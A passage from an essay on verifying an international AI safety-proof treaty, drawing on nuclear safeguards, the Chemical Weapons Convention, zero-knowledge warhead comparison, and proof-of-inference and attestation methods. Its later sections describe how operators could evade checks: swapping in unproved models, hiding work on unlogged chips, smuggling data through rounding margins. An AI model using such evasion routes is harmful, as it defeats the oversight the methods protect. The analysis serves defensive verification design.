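AI has no good equivalent of the swipe samples used in nuclear inspections. A data centre's heavy electricity use and heat may help outsiders find it, but a model with a safety proof would look much the same from outside as a model of the same size without one. A deleted model also leaves no physical residue for inspectors to sample.

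Making material for a bomb takes long enough for inspectors to notice. Training a frontier model is also slow, occupying thousands of chips for weeks or months, but after training, an operator could replace the proved model with another in the few minutes it takes to load a file. If negotiators based a timeliness goal on how long a violator needs, as the IAEA does, inspectors would have to detect the replacement within minutes. Monthly visits would be nearly useless, and the agency would need equipment permanently in place, such as the reporting chips that Petrie and colleagues describe.

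An AI threshold would also be less reliable. Eight kilograms of plutonium may be the wrong figure, but the right one depends on physics and will be the same in twenty years. A compute cap is a much looser proxy for harm. An AI agency would have to keep lowering it as algorithms improved, and the parties could dispute every revision.

### Checking for diversion and judging safety

The largest difference is in what the inspectors have to decide. A safeguards inspector checks whether all the nuclear material is accounted for, and the result is a number with a margin of error. The inspector can do the whole job at a badly designed reactor without judging whether it will melt down. Under a safety-proof clause, the agency would be responsible for judging whether an AI system is safe.

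Negotiators could try to keep that judgement away from the inspectors. If the parties agreed on the specification and the world model in advance, inspectors would only have to check that a proof checker had accepted the proof and that the proof covered the system actually running. That is close to what safeguards inspectors do now. But a world model written for a system that controls a power grid would be no use for one that designs drugs, and any world model may turn out to be wrong once the system is in use. Somebody would have to keep approving new world models, and each approval would be a judgement about safety.

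Governments have been reluctant to hand over such judgements even for reactors. The Convention on Nuclear Safety, which they adopted in 1994 after the Chernobyl disaster, relies on peer review. Each party writes a report, normally every three years, on how it keeps its civil nuclear power plants safe. The other parties read it and send written questions, and then all the parties discuss the reports in Vienna. The convention provides for no inspectors or penalties, and national regulators still decide whether to license a reactor. The IAEA publishes safety standards and sends teams of experts, but only to states that invite them.

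After the Fukushima accident, Switzerland proposed an amendment to the convention that would have pushed states to bring old reactors up to the safety aims for new ones. The United States and Russia were among those opposed, and in 2015 the parties settled for a declaration that was not legally binding. The agency's 2026 budget follows the same division of labour, with four times as much money for nuclear verification as for nuclear safety and security.

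Peer review has some value because engineers dislike having to defend poor practice in front of foreign colleagues, and most operators want to avoid accidents anyway. Safety proofs could make peer review more rigorous, since reviewers could rerun the proof checker and read the specification instead of relying on a national report. It would still be a weak basis for trust between rivals, because a government could reject its peers' criticism and deploy the system anyway.

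### The argument over an "IAEA for AI"

In May 2023, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that the world would probably need something like an IAEA for superintelligence. It would inspect projects above some level of capability or computing power, require audits and test whether the projects met safety standards. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, said a few weeks later that he was favourable to the idea. Aguirre's plan for a compute cap also includes such an agency. The agency that OpenAI's leaders proposed would have wider powers than IAEA safeguards inspectors, who don't test reactors against safety standards.

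Supporters can point out that dozens of governments have let foreign inspectors into some of their most sensitive industrial plants, partly in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology. Few people would have predicted this in 1945. Supporters can also point out that the IAEA opened in 1957 with modest powers and added the standard agreement about fifteen years later and the protocol in 1997. They can argue that an AI agency could similarly start by registering chips and take on harder work later.

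An independent agency can also make findings that would not be credible coming from any single government. In March 2003 the IAEA told the Security Council that it had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme. The IAEA was right, despite what some American officials claimed. The United States invaded anyway, but other governments had an assessment that came from neither side.

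Yasmin Afina and Patricia Lewis of the think tank Chatham House argued in 2023 that the nuclear model would not work for AI. Critics commonly stress that software is intangible and easy to copy, and that AI has thousands of ordinary uses in private companies, while relatively few organisations handle plutonium. The agency's slow growth also counts against the model. The protocol came forty years after the agency was founded, and only after Iraq had shown why it was necessary.

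I think these objections are decisive against copying nuclear safeguards for models, but much weaker for chips, which are physical, expensive and made by very few companies. The harder problem with a chip agency is political. Nuclear safeguards fall mainly on states that have promised not to build nuclear weapons, while the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France accept them only voluntarily and in part. All five have additional protocols, but NTI (2021) notes that the American one is meant to help the IAEA develop better techniques for use in other countries and contains a national security exemption. An AI agreement with similar exemptions would leave out the United States and China, where developers train most frontier models.

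## The Chemical Weapons Convention: inspecting a dual-use industry

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons in 193 states and subjects all of them, including the United States, China and Russia, to the same inspections. It is a closer precedent for AI than nuclear safeguards because it covers a large private industry. A factory that makes pesticides may be able to make a nerve agent, or the ingredients for one, so inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) visit ordinary commercial plants.

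By July 2023 the OPCW had confirmed the destruction of every stockpile its members had declared, more than 72,000 tonnes in all. It has had much less success with weapons that governments did not declare.

### Two ways to define a chemical weapon

Thiodiglycol is an ingredient of some inks and dyes, and also of mustard gas. Banning it would hurt printers, but leaving it out of the convention would let a government stockpile it openly. The drafters therefore defined a chemical weapon by its purpose, a rule lawyers call the general purpose criterion. Under Article II, in the text published by the OPCW, any toxic chemical is a weapon "except where intended for purposes not prohibited", and the types and quantities must fit those purposes. The permitted purposes include industry, farming, research, medicine, protection against chemical weapons and law enforcement. Chlorine is therefore legal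 at a waterworks, but it is a weapon if a helicopter crew intends to drop it on a village.

The criterion also covers poisons the drafters never thought of. In February 2026, five European governments concluded that the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny had died of poisoning with epibatidine, a toxin first found in a frog. Russia rejected the accusation. The convention's lists name only two toxins, ricin and saxitoxin. But Fernando Arias, then head of the OPCW, told the five governments that any use of a toxic chemical to kill or harm people counts as use of a chemical weapon, as he recalled in the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026). Laboratories have made epibatidine since the 1990s. They hoped to find new painkillers, but gave up because a safe dose was too hard to control. If the five governments are right, the same molecule has been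 both a candidate medicine and a murder weapon, and no laboratory test of it could show which use was intended.

A plant manager can't report other people's intentions on a form, so the convention also lists chemicals in three schedules. Schedule 1 contains chemicals that have a history as weapons, or a high potential for such use, and that have few peaceful uses. Many entries describe a family of molecules by structure. The entry that includes sarin, for example, covers compounds in which one of the attached carbon chains has up to ten carbon atoms. A similar compound with eleven falls under the looser rules of Schedule 2. Chemists in Moscow and Washington would apply this rule the same way, and so would a short computer program. A few dozen entries can cover a great many substances. The *Handbook on Chemicals*, a page from India's national authority for the convention (NACWC), counts 2,236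 scheduled chemicals that states had declared by the end of 2023.

Only the schedules resemble a formal specification. With a good enough model of the chemistry, an engineer might prove that a process never produces a Schedule 1 chemical, but nobody could prove that the factory's owner means no harm. The drafters needed both definitions because a weapons laboratory could evade a ban limited to the schedules by developing an unlisted poison. They needed the schedules to give inspectors something to count, since every dispute would otherwise be about motives. Article II therefore uses the schedules only to decide which chemicals states must report and open to inspection, and an unlisted chemical is still illegal if someone intends to use it as a weapon.

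A treaty clause that required only a safety proof would be like a chemical convention with schedules and no general purpose criterion. A developer whose system met the specification would have complied, even if the system caused a disaster that the drafters hadn't foreseen. Negotiators could fix this by adding a general ban on deploying AI to cause mass harm, whether or not the system is certified. A valid proof would then be evidence that a developer had met part of its duty, and governments would still have to judge whether it had met the rest.

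### Declarations and factory visits

Companies report their production to a national authority each year, and the authority passes the figures to the OPCW. The thresholds for reporting and inspection are lower for more dangerous chemicals. For the 17 chemicals on Schedule 3, a site must report production above 30 tonnes a year, and inspectors can visit once its annual production reaches 200 tonnes, according to the British government's guidance, *Chemical Weapons Convention*.

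| Category | Example | Reporting starts at (per year) | Inspection starts at (per year) | Inspections in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin | 100 grams for research or medicine | Every declared facility | 11 |
| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol | 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | Ten times the reporting threshold | 49 |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, used in making plastics | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes | 10 |
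| Other organic chemicals | Many solvents and pesticides | 200 tonnes, or 30 if they contain phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 200 tonnes | 130 |

The 200 inspections in 2025 took place in 39 states. Most were at plants that had declared no listed chemical in large amounts, because such plants often have equipment that could make one. Several thousand of these plants are open to inspection, so at 130 visits a year inspectors might not reach a typical plant for decades. Far fewer data centres can train a frontier model, so an AI agency of similar size could visit each one several times a year.

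Before the pandemic, the OPCW normally planned 241 industry inspections a year. It planned 210 for 2026 and hopes to return to 241 in 2027, but Arias warned in March that it might not manage even the 210. *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026) reported in November that the OPCW was missing a quarter of its €83 million budget, largely because the United States had not paid in full. Arias's successor, Sabrina Dallafior, told staff that operations would pause in December. An AI agency that depended on the leading AI powers for most of its money would be open to the same pressure.

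Companies let inspectors in partly because a procedure called managed access protects trade secrets during a visit. The host may cover equipment, remove papers, log off computers, and let inspectors choose a few buildings at random instead of seeing them all. The host must still answer the inspectors' questions. For inspections of suspected violations, the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* allows the host to protect secrets unrelated to the convention but requires it to make "every reasonable effort" to demonstrate compliance. If the host doesn't want to open a room, it must propose another way to settle the doubt.

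Inspectors can treat chemical samples in a similar way, by setting an instrument to report only matches with a library of relevant compounds so that it reveals nothing else about the company's product. But an instrument that searches only for scheduled chemicals will miss a new poison.

Governments worked out many of these arrangements by running trial inspections at chemical plants while they were still negotiating the convention. They could run similar trials at data centres now, before they agree on which safety proofs to require for AI systems.

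### What Syria left out

In August 2013, rockets filled with sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, on the outskirts of Damascus. The United States threatened air strikes, and Syria joined the convention the following month. It declared 27 production facilities and about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. The OPCW later confirmed that all of them had been destroyed.

President Bashar al-Assad nevertheless kept using chemical weapons, as Koblentz (2026) recounts in *Chemical Security Is National Security*. According to OPCW investigators, an air force helicopter dropped at least one gas cylinder on caves at Kafr Zeita in October 2016, injuring 35 people. A sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun in April 2017 killed more than 80.

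Unlike the nuclear inspectors in Iraq, the OPCW knew early on that Syria's declaration was wrong. The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) reports that its staff have raised 26 issues since 2014, of which 19 were still open in May 2026. In July 2020 the Executive Council, the OPCW's governing board, gave Syria 90 days to declare the facilities used for three chemical attacks in March 2017. Syria took none of the steps the council had demanded, and in April 2021 the parties to the convention suspended several of Syria's rights, including its vote.

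The inspectors made real progress only after rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024. The new government let them into undeclared sites and handed over tens of thousands of pages of documents. Syria had declared 26 locations, and the OPCW now thinks that more than 100 others may have been involved. In May 2026 inspectors found dozens of undeclared munitions. Syria regained its OPCW voting rights in July, according to Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026). In August inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026).

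Even a cooperative government can lose evidence. In August 2025, former weapons experts told the OPCW about 75 undeclared cylinders at a military base near Aleppo. Inspectors had to wait until the area was safe to visit, and the OPCW advised the authorities to leave the cylinders where they were. When the inspectors arrived on 27 January 2026, the cylinders were gone. Syrian officials said somebody had removed them on 24 December and that they had reportedly been scrapped. The inspectors saw pieces at a scrapyard that might have come from the cylinders.

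For most of a decade, the OPCW had good reason to believe that the Syrian government was hiding chemical weapons but could not make it give them up, so better detection alone would not have solved the problem. Russia protected Assad with its veto in the UN Security Council. The OPCW's members could still make some decisions without Russia's consent, because their conference can act by a two-thirds vote. In June 2018 they voted to set up a team to identify the perpetrators of chemical attacks in Syria. An AI agreement with a similar voting rule would let members act without American or Chinese consent, but the two countries might refuse to join for that reason.

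### The inspection that nobody has requested

On paper, the convention has a remedy for a false declaration. Under Article IX, any party can demand a challenge inspection of any place in another party's territory, declared or undeclared. The accused state gets as little as 12 hours' notice before the team reaches its border. The Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours of receiving the request, on the grounds that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention.

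This makes an inspection very hard to block. The council has 41 members, so blocking an inspection takes 31 votes, and neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. If both sit on the council, 39 members remain, and the inspection goes ahead if nine of them don't vote against it. Under the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft AI agreement, a single veto can block an inspection.

The inspection itself is slower than the 12-hour deadlines suggest. The host may take up to 108 hours after the team's arrival to let it inside the site, although inspectors can watch the exits for part of that time. Rules from BIS, the American bureau that would escort the inspectors, then limit the visit to 84 hours unless both sides agree to extend it. With 12 hours' notice, the whole process could take

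$$12+108+84=204\text{ hours},$$

or eight and a half days.

No state has ever requested a challenge inspection, although OPCW staff still train for one. Supporters of the convention can argue that the threat of one is enough to deter cheating and that states can usually settle their doubts more quietly. Most governments would rather ask for clarification than request an inspection, and a party that is asked has ten days to answer.

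But governments have made serious accusations without using their right to inspect. The United States has repeatedly accused Iran of violating the convention, and Cuba has accused the United States over its base at Guantanamo Bay. Syria kept undeclared bombs for more than a decade while every other party had the right to demand a search. Syria is an imperfect test, because the civil war made travel dangerous and the OPCW already had special missions there. Still, the threat of a challenge inspection didn't persuade Assad to declare everything.

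The risks to the accuser probably explain more. It has to hand over the information behind its suspicion, which may expose a spy or an intercepted message. If the host uses the wait to empty a laboratory, the inspectors may find nothing, and their report will seem to clear the host. The council can consider billing the accuser for an abusive request. The accused can also retaliate by demanding to see one of the accuser's own secret sites. The United States would also be demanding access that it might not grant, because its law allows the president to refuse a challenge inspection on national security grounds. A public accusation carries few of these risks, which would explain why governments have made accusations without requesting inspections. Each year without a request also makes the first one look more hostile.

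The OPCW can't solve this by acting alone. When states raised reports of chemical weapons use in Sudan's civil war, Arias said his staff had "no authority to act on its own initiative".

The parties to an AI agreement would have these same reasons for restraint, and a rival's data centre might also contain military systems. They would do better to make surprise visits routine. The agency could choose sites by lot, or each party could have a fixed number of visits a year. The New START treaty on nuclear arms, for example, allowed the United States and Russia up to 18 inspections each a year, and both inspected regularly until the pandemic without having to accuse the other of anything.

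### Two years to update a list

On 4 March 2018, the former Russian intelligence officer Sergei Skripal and his daughter collapsed in Salisbury, England, after someone put a nerve agent on his front door. Both survived, but a local woman, Dawn Sturgess, died that July after handling a perfume bottle that contained the same poison. It was one of the Novichok agents, which Soviet chemists had developed from the 1970s onwards. Britain blamed Russia, which denied involvement. The OPCW had confirmed the destruction of Russia's entire declared chemical weapons stockpile less than six months before the attack.

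The attack was plainly illegal under the general purpose criterion, but no schedule named the Novichok agents, so states had no duty to report them as Schedule 1 chemicals. The agents were left off even though the Russian chemist Vil Mirzayanov had revealed the programme in 1992 and published chemical structures in 2008. Some governments reportedly avoided discussing the agents because a public list could help others make them. People who write specifications for AI will face the same dilemma, since a precise description of the pathogens that a model must never help design would also guide terrorists.

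The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed an addition to Schedule 1 in October 2018, and Russia made its own proposal. The parties adopted both by consensus on 27 November 2019, almost 21 months after the poisoning. The new entries took effect on 7 June 2020, 27 months after the poisoning. They were the first changes to the schedules since the convention began.

By diplomatic standards this was quick, and it took a notorious attack to bring it about. By the standards of AI it was very slow. At the threefold yearly gain in efficiency that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft cites, the computation needed for a given level of ability would fall over 27 months by a factor of

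$$3^{27/12}\approx 12,$$

so a compute cap that was right when the negotiators began would be about twelve times too high when their revision took effect.

Parties to an AI agreement could let an agency add rules to the specification immediately, with each rule standing unless a majority voted it down. This would be much faster, but adding a rule would be more disruptive than adding a chemical to the OPCW's schedules. Companies that make a newly listed chemical have to file new declarations and perhaps receive inspectors, while AI developers would need new proofs for systems already in use, because the old proofs wouldn't cover the new rule. The parties would have to decide whether hospitals and power companies could keep running those systems in the meantime, and a government that wanted to protect its own developers would have a strong motive to vote the rule down.

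## Checking a secret object without seeing it: warheads and AI models

A chemical company can cover one secret machine and show inspectors the rest of the plant, but this doesn't work when the secret is the object the inspectors have come to check. No government would let foreigners open one of its nuclear warheads, and a leading AI developer would be about as unwilling to hand over its model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training. Yet a foreign government that can't examine the weights has no obvious way to tell whether the model in use is the one with the safety proof. Arms-control scientists have worked on the warhead problem since the 1990s, and cryptographers have recently made rapid progress on the AI version.

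### Inspectors who see only a green light

In 1996 the United States, Russia and the IAEA started the Trilateral Initiative, a project to put plutonium and highly enriched uranium from weapons programmes under permanent monitoring. Shea, who ran the IAEA's office for the project throughout its six years, writes in *The Trilateral Initiative* that monitoring was difficult because much of this material was still in classified forms. Ordinary safeguards measurements would have revealed weapon secrets, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids the nuclear powers to help other countries build weapons.

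The negotiators first looked for a detector that couldn't pick up secrets, but found none. They settled on an information barrier, which lets a detector measure everything but shows the inspector only whether the object passes or fails. A computer behind the barrier would check that the object contained plutonium, that it had at least ten times as much plutonium-239 as plutonium-240 (as weapons plutonium does in both countries), and that its mass was above an agreed minimum.

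Passing these tests would not have shown that an object came from a warhead. The negotiators considered testing for that too, but decided that the security problems would be far greater. The weaker check was good enough for disarmament, since a kilogram of weapons plutonium under permanent monitoring is unavailable for bombs wherever it came from.

Glaser, Barak and Goldston point out in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* that a host that knows the limits also knows how far it can cheat without being detected. If the minimum is 3 kilograms and a part contains 4, the host can remove a kilogram and still get a green light.

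By 2002 the working group had found no technical problem that would stop the IAEA from doing the job. But the Bush and Putin administrations were less enthusiastic about the project than their predecessors, and the three parties ended it. Scientists demonstrated a prototype of the measuring system in 2009, but neither country has put weapons material under the scheme.

### Equipment that both sides can examine

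The host and the inspector must both trust an information barrier. The host worries that the device will secretly store or transmit the full measurement, while the inspector worries that it will show a green light whatever is in the container, especially since the device usually stays with the host between visits. Designing the device together helps, as it would with flexHEGs, but each side must still confirm that the actual device in the room matches the design.

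Modern processors have too many transistors for anyone to inspect them all for a hidden switch; an Nvidia H100 has 80 billion. Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser therefore built an experimental information barrier around the 6502, the 1975 processor used in the Apple II home computer. It has about 3,500 transistors, which are large enough to examine under an optical microscope. Its age also helps, because its designers could hardly have planned to sabotage a warhead inspection decades later, and either side can buy old chips from sellers who don't know how they will be used.

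A 6502 processor is fast enough to sort counts from a radiation detector, but it could never run a frontier model. Negotiators on AI could still apply the same principle and keep the part that both sides must trust as small and simple as possible. A proof checker of a few hundred lines would fit that role much better than a data centre.

### Comparing two warheads without measuring either

Glaser, Barak and Goldston wanted to do without the information barrier. They borrowed the idea of a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else about the secret behind it. They explain the idea with marbles.

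Suppose Alice has two bags with the same number of marbles and wants to convince Bob of this without telling him the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets. For each pair, she picks a large random number and puts that many marbles in both buckets. Bob opens nine pairs of his choice and confirms that the numbers match. Alice then empties one bag into each bucket of the remaining pair, and Bob counts the marbles in both. If each bucket held 5,214 marbles and each bag held 37, he finds 5,251 in both buckets. He now knows that the bags match, but not how many of the marbles came from them. If Alice had rigged one pair to hide a difference between the bags, there would have been only a one in ten chance that Bob left that pair unopened.

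*A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014) describes the version for warheads, which compares a warhead due for dismantlement with a reference warhead that both sides accept as genuine. Neutrons pass through each object and strike an array of detectors behind it, which would normally record an image of the inside, like an X-ray. The detectors contain droplets that turn into bubbles when neutrons hit them, and the host secretly puts some bubbles into each detector beforehand.

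The host chooses each detector's starting number of bubbles so that every detector should finish with the same total, say 5,000. A detector starts with 1,800 bubbles if the genuine warhead would let through enough neutrons to add 3,200, and with 4,300 if it would let through only enough to add 700.

1. The host brings two identically prepared arrays, without revealing the starting numbers.
2. The inspector decides at random which array goes behind which object.
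3. A neutron source irradiates both objects for the same time.
4. The inspector counts the bubbles in both arrays.

If the objects match, every detector shows about 5,000 bubbles and the inspector sees a blank image. The counts would normally vary at random by about 71 either way, the square root of 5,000. If this variation were larger in some detectors than in others, it could reveal information, so the host also varies the starting numbers at random. The variation in the total is then the same in every detector, however much of the total came from the warhead.

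Suppose that the host has removed some of the plutonium from the warhead due for dismantlement. Starting numbers suited to the altered warhead would produce a blank image behind it, but a visible difference behind the genuine one. The host therefore has to guess which array the inspector will put where, and has an even chance of being wrong. With fresh arrays and a fresh choice each time, the chance of catching the host within $n$ rounds is

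$$1-\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^n,$$

which is 50 per cent after one round and about 97 per cent after five. Glaser and Goldston (2015) give the figure after five rounds as 95 per cent. In computer simulations of an earlier electronic version, Glaser and colleagues found that removing 800 grams of plutonium left a clear pattern.

*A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016) reports a later laboratory test of the idea. The researchers used neutrons and bubble detectors to determine whether two objects were identical without revealing their shape or composition. The detectors contain no electronics, which removes the most obvious place to hide a switch. The test objects were arrangements of steel and aluminium cubes, so the experiment supports the method of comparison but doesn't show how it would perform on a real warhead in a military store.

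The method shows only that two objects match. If the reference warhead is a fake, a perfect copy of it will pass. Both sides therefore need an independent reason to trust the reference, such as the inspector having picked it at random from missiles on active duty.

### A fingerprint for a model

For AI, the reference would be the model that has the safety proof. Its owner can identify it without revealing it by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint, a short string that a standard formula computes from the weights. Changing a single weight changes the fingerprint completely, and nobody knows a practical way to find two sets of weights with the same fingerprint. The owner also adds a secret random number to the formula's input so that a rival with a suspected copy of the weights can't check it against the published fingerprint.

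The owner then has to establish two claims about the same fingerprint, `c`:

```
c = fingerprint(weights, secret random number)

safety claim: the weights behind c belong to a system whose
              safety proof the agreed checker accepts
reply claim:  the weights behind c, given prompt x, produce reply y
```

A foreign government that accepts both can conclude, without seeing the model's weights, that reply `y` came from a system with a safety proof.

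The safety claim is the harder of the two to check. As with proof-carrying code, the formula to be proved depends on the system's code, which here includes the secret weights. The owner could run the proof checker inside a zero-knowledge proof, but this multiplies the computation needed for a check that may already be large. Or both governments could run the checker on a sealed machine that shows only pass or fail.

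Both claims are easier to verify if the safety proof concerns a gate that blocks unacceptable outputs, as in the designs of Dalrymple and colleagues. The owner could publish the gate's code in full and would then only have to show that every output went through it, which takes far less computation than proving what a huge model did.

A fingerprint of the weights also doesn't fully describe a running system. A model with access to a laboratory's equipment can do things that the same model can't do in a chat window. So the published fingerprint should cover the standing instructions, the tools and any gate as well as the weights, and updating any of these would require a new safety proof, or at least a proof that the old one still applies.

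### Proving which model wrote a reply

The most direct way to establish the reply claim is to attach a zero-knowledge proof to the reply. Until recently, this took far too much computing time. *DiFR* (2025) cites a system that needed about 2,646 seconds per token (roughly a short word) for a model with 7 billion weights. A faster system, zkLLM, took 388 seconds for one run of a model that size, according to *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026).

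Anthropic and academic collaborators released FlashProve in November 2026 and describe it in *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (Anthropic, 2026). They tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta that has 400 billion weights and uses about 17 billion of them for each token. The only earlier proof for that model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens, according to Constantin's *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (2026). FlashProve processes about 110 tokens a second on one H100 chip, so 1,000 tokens take about nine seconds of chip time.

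Another system from the same month, *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), takes 92.5 seconds to prove 4,096 tokens from a model with 32 billion weights. That costs 6.4 cents at public chip rental prices.

| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model tested | 400 billion weights | 32 billion weights |
| Cost compared with running the model | 72 to 94 times | 41 to 50 times |
| Size of a proof | 19 MB for 1,024 tokens | 141 MB for 4,096 tokens |
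| Time to check a proof | 17 seconds | 19 seconds |
| Keeps the weights secret | Yes | No |
| Longest text tested | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |

Secrecy matters most for a treaty between rivals, which rules out Sable in its present form. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of its proofs would reveal a closed model's weights. But Sable proves more about each reply than FlashProve does, covering every token, where the reply stops, and any random choices among possible next words. By default, a FlashProve proof checks a single token. An optional setting checks a whole reply against a looser standard, but FlashProve doesn't check the random choices, and a reply that somebody has cut short still passes. An agent that works for hours processes far more text than either system has been tested on.

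Both systems also change the model slightly, replacing its usual arithmetic with whole-number arithmetic because a proof needs an exactly defined calculation. In Sable's main test, the changed model's first choice of the next token differed from the original's at 13.7 per cent of positions, and its score on a broad test of knowledge fell from 83.2 to 81.8 per cent. A safety proof would have to be about the whole-number version, and the owner would have to serve that version to users.

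A government that receives these proofs needs to trust the mathematics and its own copy of the checking program. FlashProve includes two checking programs, and its developers have proved in Lean that one of them accepts only what the underlying theorem covers. Pogorelec (2026) notes in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that the developers don't guarantee that their paper, Lean proofs and running code match. A foreign government would want its own experts to compare the three, which they could do in their own country.

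### Relying on the hardware's signature

Proving everything at this level of overhead would require dozens of extra chips for every chip that serves users. Attestation, which flexHEGs would use for their reports, adds much less overhead because the chip runs at close to normal speed. Miller (2026) explains in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* that an auditor compares the hardware's signed statement with published fingerprints of the code, and that public logs can preserve evidence of what ran on a given day.

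Cloud companies offer attestation mainly to protect customers from prying staff and hackers. Under a treaty, the potential attacker is the government being checked, which has the chip in its own building and can spend years attacking it. noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference* notes that Nvidia doesn't promise its H100 would withstand this. The flexHEG is meant to withstand it but is not yet in large-scale use.

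### Rerunning a sample of the work

The owner could instead log every prompt and reply, and let auditors rerun a random sample on a machine that both sides trust. The owner would have to publish a fingerprint of the log before learning which entries the auditors had picked, so that it couldn't rewrite them.

Rerunning the same model can give slightly different results. Computers round after each addition, so the order of additions matters. If a machine keeps three digits, adding 0.004 to 1.00 twice leaves 1.00, because each sum rounds back down. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008, and the total rounds to 1.01. Graphics chips add millions of numbers in an order that depends on the chip, the software and how many requests the chip is handling at once.

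Auditors have often accepted approximate matches for this reason, but a cheat could exploit the margin to smuggle out a message in tiny deviations or fit unreported work in among the reported requests. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that the margin is mostly unnecessary. Results matched to the last bit when the type of chip, software, number format, division of the model among chips and number of simultaneous requests were the same. The exceptions came from a few software routines that add numbers in whatever order they arrive, and a treaty could ban those routines. The owner would have to record only one extra number per step, the count of simultaneous requests.

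Adding an unreported request usually changed the rounding in the other requests, so an exact rerun could reveal it. But when the chips were reading prompts of more than about 4,000 tokens, the number of simultaneous requests stopped affecting the results, so a hidden request could leave them unchanged.

The machine that does the rerunning must hold the secret weights, so it would have to stay under the owner's control and show auditors only pass or fail. The two governments would have to build and check this information barrier together, as they would for a warhead. Cankaya offers a program that reproduces the calculations of several Nvidia chips on an ordinary processor, so the trusted machine needn't contain the newest AI chips, which are the hardest for a suspicious government to examine. The machine can also be slow if the sample is small.

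As with finished chips, checking a small sample can catch frequent cheating. If 1 per cent of the logged replies came from the wrong model, 300 random checks would find at least one with probability $1-0.99^{300}$, or about 95 per cent, whether the log holds a hundred thousand replies or a billion. The odds are the same if the owner supplies zero-knowledge proofs for the sample instead. At FlashProve's speed, proving 300 replies of 1,024 tokens would take one chip about 47 minutes, so the computation each proof needs is much less of an obstacle than it first seems.

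The Trilateral Initiative also sized its samples to detect a loss of about 1 per cent of the stock, because losing that much plutonium could matter strategically. That threshold is harder to defend for AI, because a single reply that explains how to make a weapon could do enormous harm, and 300 checks would have a 0.03 per cent chance of finding it among a million replies. Sampling therefore suits a rule against routinely running an unproved model better than a rule against running it even once.

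| Method | Extra computation | What the other government must trust | What a cheat might exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge proof | 72 to 94 times the work for each reply proved | The mathematics and its own checking program | Random choices that the proof doesn't cover |
| Attestation | Little | The maker of the chip and its case | Physical access to the chip |
| Rerunning a sample | One extra run for each reply checked | A jointly built machine that holds the weights | Rare violations |

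States could use attestation for all the work and also demand proofs or reruns for a random sample, which would catch a government that had broken its chips' security and often exploited the breach. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* recommends combining such methods with intelligence, whistleblowers and audits, and defining a narrow set of claims that outsiders can check while the weights and data stay secret.

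Chinese and Western researchers are also starting to work on this together. On 24 November, the Safe AI Forum published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), by American, European and Chinese authors. It discusses three complementary ways to check AI commitments, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. Shih and colleagues caution that some mechanisms are more mature than others and that finding arrangements both countries can accept will take more research and testing.

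### What a perfect match leaves open

Even if this system works and every reply from a declared data centre comes with a valid proof that the approved model wrote it, the model may still cause any kind of harm that the drafters of the safety specification forgot. Investigators could then use the proof to confirm that the approved model was responsible.

The owner may also run a second model. A company with 1,000 chips could use 900 for the approved model and 100 for an unproved one whose replies never enter the log. The auditors would find nothing wrong with any reply they sampled. They could catch the company by comparing the logged work with what 1,000 chips can do, but the company might claim that the other 100 were idle or under repair. To check that claim, the auditors would need some way to monitor the chips themselves.

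Warhead inspectors face the same limit. Persbo and Bjorningstad write that inspectors may be able to expose a fake weapon with fairly high certainty, but are unlikely to confirm that a state has declared all its warheads. Lui (2026) likewise writes in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification* that zero-knowledge proofs and sampled reruns need separate measures to account for undeclared computation. If the 100 chips were in an undeclared building, the auditors wouldn't know there was a gap to explain.

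## Finding AI systems that a state has not declared

A government that wants to secretly run a model without a safety proof can either use a data centre that no other party knows about or use declared chips and leave the work out of its reports. A safety-proof clause depends on detecting both, because a valid proof for one system does not show that another is safe.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats hidden data centres and undeclared work as separate problems that need separate checks, and points out that a cheating state will choose whichever is easier. If inspectors would discover 80 per cent of hidden data centres but only 20 per cent of undeclared jobs on declared chips, a state would use the declared chips and face a 20 per cent chance of getting caught, however good the search for hidden data centres was. A state could also do a little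 of both and stay under the limit in each. To prevent this, Baker and colleagues suggest setting the limit for each check at half the overall limit.

### Looking for buildings or looking for chips

The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) gives an optimistic view of the search for hidden sites, because large-scale AI needs a lot of equipment, usually in big data centres, which are easier to monitor than data or algorithms.

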